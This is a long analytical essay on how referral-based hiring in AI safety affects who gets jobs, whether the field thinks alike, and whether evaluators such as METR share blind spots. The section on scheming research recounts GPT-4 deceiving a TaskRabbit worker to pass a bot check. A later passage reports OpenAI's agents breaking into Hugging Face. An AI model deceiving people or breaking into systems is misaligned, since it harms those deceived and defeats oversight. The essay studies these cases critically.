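Small networks can also give their members a poor idea of who is available. Zurek reports that governance organisations appear to need experienced political operators. Yet several people in AI safety told a public-health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, that former officials were too rigid and rule-bound for the work. The specialist replied that public-health staff constantly have to design responses to new problems without enough information or money. This is one person's experience, but an employer who knew a few former officials would be less likely to generalise about them.

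Some obstacles for officials are unrelated to networks. Government posts may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and policy staff often have to live in Washington or Brussels.

Zurek also wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community, apart from organisers in effective altruism. A reader objected that environmental, labour, religious and public-health movements had been recruiting and organising people for decades. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is some 130 years old and has about four million members. Zurek agreed that such people exist but said there was no obvious place to look for them. That is a smaller claim, because employers who don't know any experienced organisers may struggle to find one even if many exist.

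Distance also makes it harder to get hired. Uladzislau Linnik had run operations for small companies in several former Soviet countries before moving towards AI safety. Employers in the field did not recognise the companies or universities on his CV, and he lived too far from its main centres to meet people in person. Work tests that take several days on site also exclude people who can't get a visa or leave their current job. Another reader of Zurek's review complained that discussions of talent are usually about people in the United States and Europe, and that the few openings for everyone else are mostly technical.

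People without contacts often have to work unpaid before they can find paid work. Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months volunteering to redesign websites for two AI safety organisations and attending events, with paid work as a side project. By June 2026, Marais had promising leads but no contract. A commenter asked whether the field was selecting people who could withstand a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Marais thought some selection of this kind might be appropriate in a field that depends on a few donors. But a person with friends in the right organisation can often skip those months, and employers learn nothing about other candidates' ability from their being unable to afford months of unpaid work.

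### Women in referral networks

People may not recommend suitable candidates they know. The best evidence comes from an experiment in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, 2018). A research organisation in Malawi advertised survey jobs with posters, tested everyone who applied, and then offered each applicant a fee for referring a friend or relative. It randomly assigned applicants to refer a man, refer a woman, or refer someone of either sex.

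Women made up 38% of the people who answered the posters. Beaman and colleagues report in their 2016 draft that when applicants had a free choice, only 30% of the people they referred were women. The difference came from the men, who referred other men 77% of the time. Women referred women 43% of the time, close to the share of women among the original applicants.

Men did know women who could do the job. Whether the organisation told them to refer a woman or a man, 84% found someone, and the women were as likely as the men to pass the tests. Offering men a bonus if their candidate passed didn't lead them to choose more women, but those who had to refer a man found better candidates. With a bonus on offer, 62% of candidates passed when men had to refer a man, compared with 41% when they had to refer a woman. The men may have been worse at judging which women they knew would do well than which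 men would.

The people making referrals in this experiment were applicants themselves, so they may have avoided naming strong rivals, and survey work in Malawi is very different from AI research. But the men knew suitable women and mostly didn't name them until someone asked. Likewise, an AI safety researcher who gives an employer two names has not listed every suitable person they know.

Referrals don't always make a workforce more uniform. Rubineau and Fernandez (2015), in *Tipping points*, modelled a job that recruits through its own staff. Let m be the proportion of men among the people hired through men's referrals, and w the proportion of women among those hired through women's. In the long run, the share of women in the job approaches

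(1 − m) / (2 − m − w).

If both figures are 95%, women's share approaches 0.05 / 0.10, or one half, whatever it was at the start, because the few women whom men bring in then bring in many more. With the rates from Malawi, 77% and 43%, it approaches 0.23 / 0.80, or about 29%. The final share therefore depends on how the two groups' habits differ, not on how strongly people in general prefer their own gender.

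Rubineau and Fernandez conclude that referrals separate men and women mainly when another factor also does so, such as men making more referrals or women being less inclined to apply. They cite a study of 60 American hospitals in which gender segregation was lower at hospitals that relied more on networks to recruit nurses. *The Trojan-horse mechanism*, which uses data on every workplace in the Stockholm region from 2000 to 2017, reports strong evidence that network recruitment can reduce segregation.

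None of this research covers AI safety. Participants in Linnik and Ismaili's first study described the field as young and demographically homogeneous, but nobody has published the rates at which its men and women recommend each other. Without those rates, we can't say whether referrals are improving or worsening the field's gender balance.

### Would the overlooked people do well?

Defenders can answer that employers have good reasons to pass over many impressive outsiders. Like the organisation where candidates with excellent résumés did badly in work trials, other recruiters in Linnik and Ismaili's second study found that many genuine applicants couldn't do the work when tested. An employer with that experience might reasonably doubt that a long career elsewhere is strong evidence that a candidate can do the work.

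But another hiring manager in the same study routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. The work trials also revealed a strong candidate whom the organisation would probably have missed by reading CVs or asking friends. The trials are evidence that CVs can mislead, but not that people with contacts perform better, because nobody reported how those people did on the same tasks. This is the easiest part of the dispute to settle, since employers could give referred and unreferred candidates the same tests without telling the markers who had been referred.

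Another defence is that some jobs need context that takes years to acquire. Zurek argues that this is true of field-building, where someone who trains newcomers or advises donors has to know which organisations do good work, what staff they will need and how priorities are changing, and can't learn this from a reading group. By contrast, employers can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside. Participants in Linnik and Ismaili's first study disagreed about research managers. One thought even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research, while another thought a senior person could pick up the context in weeks.

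One governance grantmaker told Zurek that it was usually better to hire a committed young person and give them time to learn than to hire an experienced outsider, who didn't always turn out well. The grantmaker also doubted that people learn much about what works from years of political advocacy, because the results are slow and unclear. Zurek points out that this grantmaker had started young. If the grantmaker is right about advocacy, insiders may also have learned less than they think from their years in AI safety, where results are slow and unclear too.

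The existing evidence doesn't justify requiring context for every job or dismissing it altogether. At least one senior outsider became effective within weeks, so not every senior job requires years of immersion. But that person dealt with outside institutions, where previous experience probably helped a great deal, and the case provides little evidence about choosing which research to fund. Employers could learn more by recording how long new staff take to work independently in each kind of job.

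### Will growth correct the pattern?

Some participants in Linnik and Ismaili's first study expected the problem to fade as AI safety became better known and attracted older and more varied people. Others thought referral networks would keep reproducing themselves, especially now that the programmes that once gave outsiders a recognised credential carry less weight.

Growth does give the field many chances to widen its networks. By Stephen McAleese's rough count, it grew from 400 to 1,100 full-time staff between 2022 and 2025, so at least 700 people, nearly two-thirds of the 2025 total, must have arrived in those three years. If many came from outside the field's existing networks, they brought new contacts. But the count doesn't show where they came from, and a field can grow quickly by drawing more people from the same universities and fellowships.

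The models partly support both sides. Bolte and colleagues show that an early advantage eventually disappears if neither group receives more than its proportionate share of referrals when jobs are evenly divided, and if employers still find it worthwhile to hire from the pool. This could take many generations of workers if people strongly favour their own group. But a generation in the model can be as short as a hiring season, so in a fast-growing field it might take years rather than decades.

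Applied to insiders and outsiders, the formula from Rubineau and Fernandez suggests a less hopeful possibility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the people hired through insiders' referrals are insiders, while half of those hired through the referrals of newcomers from outside are outsiders. The share of outsiders then settles at 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. Insiders are quite likely to refer their own group more often than outsiders do, because a former civil servant who has spent three years in AI safety will mostly know other people in AI safety. Unlike a woman who joins a male workforce, an outsider who joins the field gradually loses the trait that set them apart, and their recommendations may come to resemble everyone else's.

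Costly training can make the pattern permanent. In an extension of their model, Bolte and colleagues suppose that people must pay for training before they know whether anyone will refer them. People with few contacts have less to gain from training, so fewer of them train and get jobs, and fewer can refer others later. In one numerical example, both groups end up with equal employment when training costs 1% of a productive worker's output, but the group that starts ahead stays ahead when it costs 7.5%.

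Those thresholds depend on the illustration's numbers, and people who fear a catastrophe will keep trying for longer than people who only want higher pay. But the model's situation resembles that of a professional who must spend months on courses and volunteer work without knowing whether a job will follow. The seven interviewees who could no longer justify the effort had made the decision the model describes. To find out whether growth is making that decision rarer, someone would have to record over several years how many new staff come from outside the field and how they heard about their jobs. Linnik and Ismaili published both studies within a single year, so the studies can't show how the field is changing.

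## Does hiring from one network make the field think alike?

Outsiders who join AI safety gradually get to know the same people as everyone else in the field, and critics suspect that they also adopt the same opinions. These critics fear an epistemic monoculture, a community whose members share so many assumptions and methods that alternatives go unexplored. Hiring very able people through contacts wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because ability doesn't help much if everyone is working on the same mistaken idea.

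### From recommendations to research agendas

The argument is that people tend to recommend those who think as they do, because when results are slow to arrive, they judge a colleague's reasoning partly by whether they accept its conclusions. Newcomers notice who gets recommended, so they choose topics that senior people admire and keep some of their doubts to themselves. After a few years, most of the field is working on a small number of agendas, and the people working on them decide whom to recommend next.

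Favouring like-minded people can't produce a monoculture by itself. Rubineau and Fernandez's formula, which they applied to men and women, also works for opinions. If supporters of a popular agenda and sceptics make recommendations at the same rate, and 85% of each camp's recruits share its view, the two camps will eventually be equal in size, however few sceptics there were at first. But if only 60% of the sceptics' recruits remain sceptics, because others adapt to the majority, sceptics will end up as about 27% of the total (0.15 / 0.55). The argument that network hiring makes the field think alike therefore depends heavily on newcomers conforming.

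The field gives newcomers some reason to think like its existing members. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires prospective members to earn "significant trust" from existing ones. According to Transformer, the suggested way to do this is to post a lot of excellent work on LessWrong, and the forum's moderators don't consider a job in alignment sufficient. Newcomers who want to join therefore have an incentive to write what current members will admire. That may well include good objections, and the rule presumably keeps out a lot of poor work.

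In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety community forms its beliefs. They looked at web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, according to Princeton CITP, the university centre where they worked. They concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

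In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They read the same blogs and a small canon of books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it because the work seemed urgent.

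If people read these books before they are hired, employers may be selecting people who already agree, and would find many of them in an open hiring round too. An ethnography can show how opinions spread, but not how varied they would be if employers recruited differently. Ahmed is also sceptical of the field's central fears, which she described on the podcast as speculative. The research began in 2022, when the field was much smaller. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that AI safety has since responded to complaints of ideological homogeneity by including more work on governance and the safety of whole systems.

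*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues' work to warn about the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers document their evidence and publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims. These practices could reduce the harm from a close-knit community without changing whom it hires.

### Can researchers be too well connected?

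Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) shows how sensible people can agree on the wrong answer. In his example, four medical researchers are choosing between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to go badly, with results that have a probability of 0.4 if it is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

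If all four see both results, Bayes' rule takes the most optimistic researcher from 66% to

(0.66 × 0.4²) / (0.66 × 0.4² + 0.34 × 0.6²) = 0.106 / 0.228 = 46%.

The others are even less hopeful, so nobody tests the new treatment again or discovers the mistake. Two such bad results would occur 16% of the time. If the optimist had seen only their own bad result, they would have stayed at about 56% and run another test.

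Zollman was writing about communication, but hiring affects the opinions people start with. If the optimist had begun at 75%, the two bad results would have left them at 57%, and they would have kept testing the new treatment. If all four had begun at 45%, nobody would have tested it. An institute that hires only people close to the field's average opinion is unlikely to employ someone optimistic enough to keep testing after bad results.

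In Zollman's simulations, groups of three to ten researchers were less likely to settle on the better treatment when everyone saw each other's results than when each researcher saw only two neighbours' results. However, they settled much faster when everyone saw all the results. Some arrangements made groups slightly more reliable but much slower.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limited communication helps only under narrow conditions. In the original simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. A researcher would need to treat about two million patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the new treatment worked 60% of the time, about 200 would be enough. When Rosenstock and colleagues increased the difference, the size of the group or the amount of data in each batch, the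 benefit tended to disappear, but the delay remained.

Some of AI safety may be hard enough for the effect to matter. Nobody can run repeated trials on AI systems far more capable than any that exist, and only several hundred people do technical research in the field. But a team can quickly find out whether a monitoring tool catches a known kind of misbehaviour, and would gain nothing by ignoring other teams' results. People who expect very powerful AI soon may also have good reason to prefer speed. In the *Testimonial Norms* model, insular communities make discoveries sooner, although the results spread less accurately.

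In other models, people influence each other more directly. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), the wish to agree with others is enough to leave a group permanently believing something false. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) describes how this can happen without that wish. People take turns drawing three marbles from a bag in private, then announce whether they think it holds more red or more blue. If the first three announce red, a fourth who drew two blues and a red should still announce red, because the first person must have drawn at least two reds. Everyone afterwards reasons similarly, so a long run of agreement may rest on one or two draws. Likewise, a young researcher who sees ten respected people working on one agenda may be seeing only a couple of independent judgments.

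Zollman also points out that trying an unpopular option puts the person who does it at a disadvantage, while the whole group benefits from what they learn, so people explore less than would be best for the group. The disadvantage is probably greater for a researcher who will soon need a recommendation from someone working on the popular option.

*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) examines published claims about how particular drugs affect particular genes. When a few scientists had collaborated on several papers making the same claim, they were much more likely to draw on the same literature, use the same methods and agree with their own earlier work. Later experiments were much less likely to confirm their findings. This can't prove that close collaboration caused the errors, since some claims may attract both close-knit groups and weak evidence. But it suggests that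 AI safety researchers should worry more about who tests a claim, and with what methods, than about whether the people involved are friends.

### Diverse teams and expert teams

Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) made a well-known argument for mixed teams in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and simulated solvers search for high values. Each solver has a list of three numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the list 2, 5, 11 checks the points 2, 5 and 11 steps ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to one.

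Hong and Page compared a team of the ten solvers that did best alone with a team of ten chosen at random. Each member started where the previous one had got stuck. On average, the random team scored about two points higher out of 100. The best solvers had similar lists, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

They also proved a theorem that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem practically assumes its conclusion. Its conditions require that wherever one solver gets stuck, another can make progress, so a large random group will always find the best solution. The group of the best, drawn from a very large pool, ends up being copies of one solver, which by assumption sometimes fails.

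If the best solver fails on 5% of problems, twenty copies of it will fail on the same 5%. Twenty different solvers that each fail on 20% will together solve every problem, as long as they never all fail on the same one. But an employer can't tell from this example whether the field's leading researchers resemble copies of one another.

Thompson's objection greatly weakens the theorem, but the simulation still illustrates a real possibility. Zollman reviews later work and concludes that varied approaches help with hard problems, where the obvious improvements lead to dead ends, but matter little for easy ones. He adds that these models are about diversity of opinion or behaviour, which has a complicated relationship with demographic diversity.

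The solvers in Hong and Page's simulation also agree completely about which solutions are better and never misunderstand each other. The result therefore supports hiring people with different methods, but it doesn't show that hiring people with different aims would help. A defender of network hiring could accept this result and still insist on mission alignment.

### Cremer's objection to value-alignment

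In *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* (2020), the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer argued that insisting on shared values is a risk. She accepted that people who agree work together efficiently, which helps early on. But effective altruism is trying to do good over the long term, amid great uncertainty, so it will make mistakes and needs ways to notice them. People with the same values, she argued, are likely to share assumptions that none of them thinks to question, so their errors would build up unnoticed. She thought the movement's respect for intelligence and its deference to a few leaders made this worse.

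One reply is that shared values don't require shared beliefs. Two people who both want to prevent a catastrophe can disagree about almost everything else, and each may listen more readily to criticism from someone with the same aim. This is a good argument for caring about mission alignment, but employers who ask about community events and vocabulary also select people who have read and discussed the same things, and Cremer's objection is strongest against that practice.

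Another reply concerns trust. In *casebash's shortform*, the forum user casebash responded to three people from one organisation founding a start-up, apparently Mechanize. casebash agreed that organisations that forecast or evaluate AI benefit from a range of viewpoints, because it counters bias. But casebash argued that people will not keep sharing information freely with these organisations if staff who worry less about AI use what they learn to profit from speeding it up.

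That is a reason to find out what candidates would do with what they learn. It is a weaker reason to require them to think catastrophe is likely, because someone who doubts the danger can still promise not to exploit confidential knowledge. An employer may have trouble telling who will keep that promise, but it has the same trouble with candidates who share its fears.

### Who writes papers with whom?

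Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety researchers work with people in AI ethics, a field that studies harms AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of co-author links stayed within one of the two fields. In the abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the links between the fields to 5% of papers, but in the detailed results they attribute 88.1% to the best-connected 5% of authors.

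If authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field, only about half of the links would have stayed within a field, so the separation is real. The bridging figure is much less striking. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups. So a few prolific people would connect most of the others in this network whatever they worked on.

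The 83.1% also seems to leave out people who do both kinds of work. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the authors with at least two papers as mixed. Their separate figures of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics combine to exactly 83.1% if links involving mixed authors don't count.

Most of the safety authors probably have little to do with the hiring network either. The dataset contains 9,634 people whose papers matched only safety keywords, about 16 times Stephen McAleese's count of the field's technical staff. Many of them are presumably computer scientists who study reliability and have never applied for a job at a safety organisation.

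Co-authorship is a poor guide to hiring. Specialities with different methods often collaborate little, and Roytburg and Miller didn't compare safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring fields. They excluded preprints and didn't cover forum posts, where much safety research first appears. Even if safety and ethics researchers never worked together, safety researchers might still disagree widely among themselves.

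*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the topics of 1,780 AI safety papers and 1,770 AI ethics papers. The sample included papers from safety organisations' own websites but not blog posts. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and safety papers more with anticipating risks from AI's growing abilities. Concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both sets. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that groups that share these concerns but work separately may reinvent each other's ideas.

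### AI scheming and the talking apes

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have made a more direct accusation of groupthink. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes. Scheming means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want.

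The ape research looked like a great success at first. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and appeared to sign "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But researchers collected impressive moments without working out how often such combinations of signs would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, who had started as an enthusiast, documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. After he published this, funders withdrew from the field.

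Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one experiment, a model answered dangerous questions wrongly after being told to, as any model that follows instructions would. In a famous story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could see, none of the main studies they reviewed had gone through formal peer review.

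They linked these problems partly to who was doing the research. Most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a "tight-knit community" that had argued very powerful AI might arrive soon. They suggested that worried people tend to over-interpret signs that an AI has gone rogue.

The criticisms of method are detailed and hold regardless of who wrote the studies. The groupthink explanation has much less support, because Summerfield and colleagues didn't measure the overlap between authors or check whether outsiders' studies had better controls. The ape research also suggests other causes. Several separate projects made similar mistakes, which Summerfield and colleagues themselves attribute to the researchers' attachment to their animals, their hopes of fame and their lack of proper controls. Terrace, who exposed the errors, had himself believed that apes could learn language.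 If the comparison holds, better experiments may improve research on scheming more than different recruits would.

The critics work at one of the field's largest employers, but they were willing to publish an attack on some of the field's best-known research. They also took the danger seriously and wanted stronger evidence about it. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This makes worries about uncontrolled AI agents harder to dismiss as groupthink, although it doesn't make the earlier experiments sound.

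### The rush to mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain an AI system's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Many safety researchers work on it, and some of their colleagues think the number is far too high. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

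Natural language processing researchers had a different complaint. They said newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream academic venues and so kept rediscovering existing methods. This is useful evidence of isolation because others can check it by looking for the earlier papers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has described the reasons safety researchers outside academia give for not publishing in those venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

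Hiring may have contributed to the rush, but money could explain much of it. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund, and Transformer reports that some academic language researchers took up the subject in response to demand for advisers. Most of these academics already had university careers and hadn't depended on the safety network for jobs, so if they moved in the same direction as the field's own recruits, the shift didn't require network hiring.

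AI safety funding comes from few sources. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from the foundation. A small group of donors also pays for many of the programmes that train researchers. An organisation could hire entirely by open competition and still study what these donors want to fund.

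AI companies influence research too, because they control access to the most capable models. Krueger said many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the latest systems, although some company employees have little more access than academics. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff avoided projects they didn't expect the company to let them publish. Even a varied group of recruits could end up working on similar projects under those conditions.

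Comparing organisations that have the same funder but hire differently could separate these causes, but nobody has published such a comparison. If those that recruit more outsiders pursue a wider range of research, hiring probably matters, but if they all work on much the same things, funding is the more likely cause.

The field can change its research agendas. In late 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability. A large employer had evidently changed its mind, but if other organisations simply copied it, the field would have replaced one shared opinion with another.

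### Disagreement inside the field

People in AI safety disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would cause human extinction. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, estimated the probability of an AI takeover at 22% in *My views on "doom"* (2023). Both helped shape the field and have known each other's arguments for years.

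People in AI safety also disagree about how soon very powerful AI will arrive, which affects how they work. Jacob Hilton, who now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects it within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Some of the field's most respected researchers work at AI companies, while others think safety research there makes matters worse by helping those companies. The founders of Mechanize spent years in the same circles and decided to speed up automation.

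This is strong evidence that network hiring has not produced a single set of opinions, but weaker evidence against an epistemic monoculture, because people can disagree about the answers while asking the same questions. Yudkowsky and Christiano give very different probabilities for an AI takeover, but both consider it a central danger. A specialist in arms control or industrial accidents might start with different questions, such as who will control the systems or how organisations come to ignore warnings.

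Disagreement among leaders also doesn't show that their junior colleagues think independently. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews held in 2023 and early 2024, asked participants to answer from their own understanding as far as possible and avoid deferring to others. That was a sensible way to find out what they believed, but people get no such instruction when they choose a research topic or apply for a job, and they may defer much more then.

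## Do shared staff and friendships spread the same blind spots?

A field whose members think alike can still catch its mistakes if its organisations check one another's work. Outside evaluators examine AI companies' models, funders assess research groups before awarding grants, and government institutes run their own tests. These checks are most useful when the people doing them notice different things. Critics of close-knit hiring worry that the checkers learned from the same people, have worked for one another and are often friends. If so, they may have shared blind spots, which are errors that several people or organisations miss for the same reason.

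### Moves between companies, evaluators and funders

The best-documented example is METR, the non-profit that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became independent in December 2023. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, and by late 2025 he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer reported that he was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it had also hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and another funder, Longview Philanthropy. METR is also a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute and a technical adviser to the European AI Office.

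*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Joe Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced similar careers across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that promotes independent evaluation. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, had been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and AI programme director at Longview. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, had been a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce.

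Bak-Coleman was looking for ties, so his map can't show how common they are. He calls it incomplete, and it leaves out evaluators' staff who have never worked for a company or a funder. It also doesn't show how people got their jobs, and somebody who left OpenAI for METR may have answered an advertisement. An evaluator would struggle to inspect the training of advanced models without a few staff who have done that work, and most people who have done it learned it at the companies.

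### Apparent and demonstrated conflicts

A conflict of interest is apparent when an outsider could reasonably suspect that a reviewer's ties affect the review. Showing that they did affect it requires further evidence, such as a conclusion that the reviewer softened, or a pattern of kinder findings from reviewers with closer ties. Critics of AI evaluators have so far documented many apparent conflicts but have not shown that any of them affected a review.

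According to Bak-Coleman, METR's policy counts something as a conflict of interest if a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have materially less trust in the assessment. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. It has disclosed, for example, that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts company staff.

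Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes that disclosure and argues that METR would fail the standard for financial auditors, under which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges adds that Holden Karnofsky, the former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that several prominent METR employees used to hold senior posts at Coefficient. But Gyges doesn't identify a METR assessor who had such a relationship with someone they assessed, or any finding that changed because of a friendship. People who spoke to Transformer said that the field generally handled these tensions in good faith, though the magazine thought they created the appearance of a conflict.

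*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. The standard's checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. When METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, the answer was "No", although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the discussions elsewhere in the same document. Bak-Coleman also found that Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that assessed OpenAI. The report's checklist didn't mention his recent job at OpenAI. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

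These cases show a gap in the rules. They don't show that anyone's conclusions changed, but outsiders, who never see the drafts, would have trouble telling if that had happened. This is why journals ask authors to declare their interests without waiting for proof of bias.

Such declarations do nothing about shared blind spots. A reviewer with no friends at the company and no wish to work there could still miss a flaw because they learned the subject from the same people who taught its staff.

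### Reviewers who miss the same flaws

Suppose three reviewers examine a company's safety report, and each misses 30% of its flaws. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a given flaw is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that 20% of flaws lie in a blind spot that all three share, so none of them catches those. If each reviewer still misses 30% overall, each must miss 12.5% of the other flaws, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The probability that all three miss a flaw becomes

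0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 20.2%.

| Number of reviewers | Flaws that all miss, if misses are independent | Flaws that all miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% |

When reviewers share the blind spot, the second catches some additional flaws and later ones catch very few. A company that tested its reviewers one at a time wouldn't notice the problem, because each still catches as many flaws as before. Even if the blind spot covers only 5% of flaws, three reviewers together would miss 6.7%, two and a half times as many as three independent reviewers would.

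A weaker reviewer from elsewhere may therefore help more than another good one from the same circle. If an outsider who misses half of the flaws both inside and outside the blind spot replaces the third reviewer, the three together miss 21.25% × 0.5, or 10.6%, about half as many as before.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much AI evaluators' mistakes overlap. Some flaws would escape anyone, including an outsider. An outsider who lacks context may also raise false alarms that take time to investigate.

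AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints and let them publish where they disagree. That would help if their viewpoints do differ, but three evaluators with similar staff could be close to the right-hand column of the table.

### FTX and borrowed trust

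Reviewers can also miss the same problem because each assumes somebody else has checked for it. Many people think this happened with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been involved in effective altruism since his student days and had worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2017 he started a trading firm, Alameda Research, whose early staff and lenders came largely from the movement. By 2022 his foundation was a major funder of work on risks from AI, and well-known effective altruists ran its main grant programme. Meanwhile, FTX had secretly let Alameda take billions of dollars of its customers' money. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

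Some people had seen warning signs. In 2018 Alameda's other managers and about half its staff left after a dispute over how Bankman-Fried ran the firm. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that some of them had described him to leading effective altruists as dishonest and reckless. FTX didn't exist when they left, and they told *Time* they had not foreseen a fraud on that scale.

Bankman-Fried kept his good reputation in the movement, and others vouched for him. In March 2022, when Elon Musk was planning to buy Twitter, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, suggested that Musk talk to Bankman-Fried about a joint effort. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied, adding that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to humanity's long-term future. The messages became public in a lawsuit later that year. They show how someone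 giving a reference can answer a question about trust with evidence that the person shares the movement's goals.

Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. That finding doesn't settle whether leaders should have done more in response to the warnings from 2018.

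FTX also deceived professional investors who did not rely on the movement's judgment. The venture capital firm Sequoia wrote off about $214 million, and the Singaporean state investor Temasek $275 million after what it described as eight months of checks. These investors had a strong financial motive to find problems and could ask for company documents that a charity would never see, so a less insular movement might well have been fooled too. But investors also reassure each other, and a fund that sees Sequoia has invested may check less carefully.

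We can learn less about hiring from the case than people sometimes claim. A charity that accepts a donation usually can't inspect the donor's business and has a strong motive not to ask awkward questions, whereas an employer can at least give a candidate a work test.

The case supports part of the argument for references, because the people who had worked closely with Bankman-Fried gave the most accurate account of him. But their account spread less widely than his reputation for commitment. An employer who asks five well-connected people about a candidate may make the same mistake if four of them are repeating what the fifth told them and none has spoken to the colleague who left after a quarrel.

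### Criticising an organisation that gives you references

That colleague may prefer to stay quiet, like the interviewee in Linnik and Ismaili's second study who held back criticism of an organisation that had served as a reference. Someone who complains about a bad hiring process in a large profession can look for work elsewhere, but in AI safety the next organisation they apply to may be run by a friend of the person they complained about.

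If others behave the same way, the organisation hears mostly thanks and has little reason to change. Criticism would help later applicants, but the person who makes it bears the risk. The same study found that candidates learn little from employers either, and seven interviewees named better feedback as one of the field's biggest opportunities.

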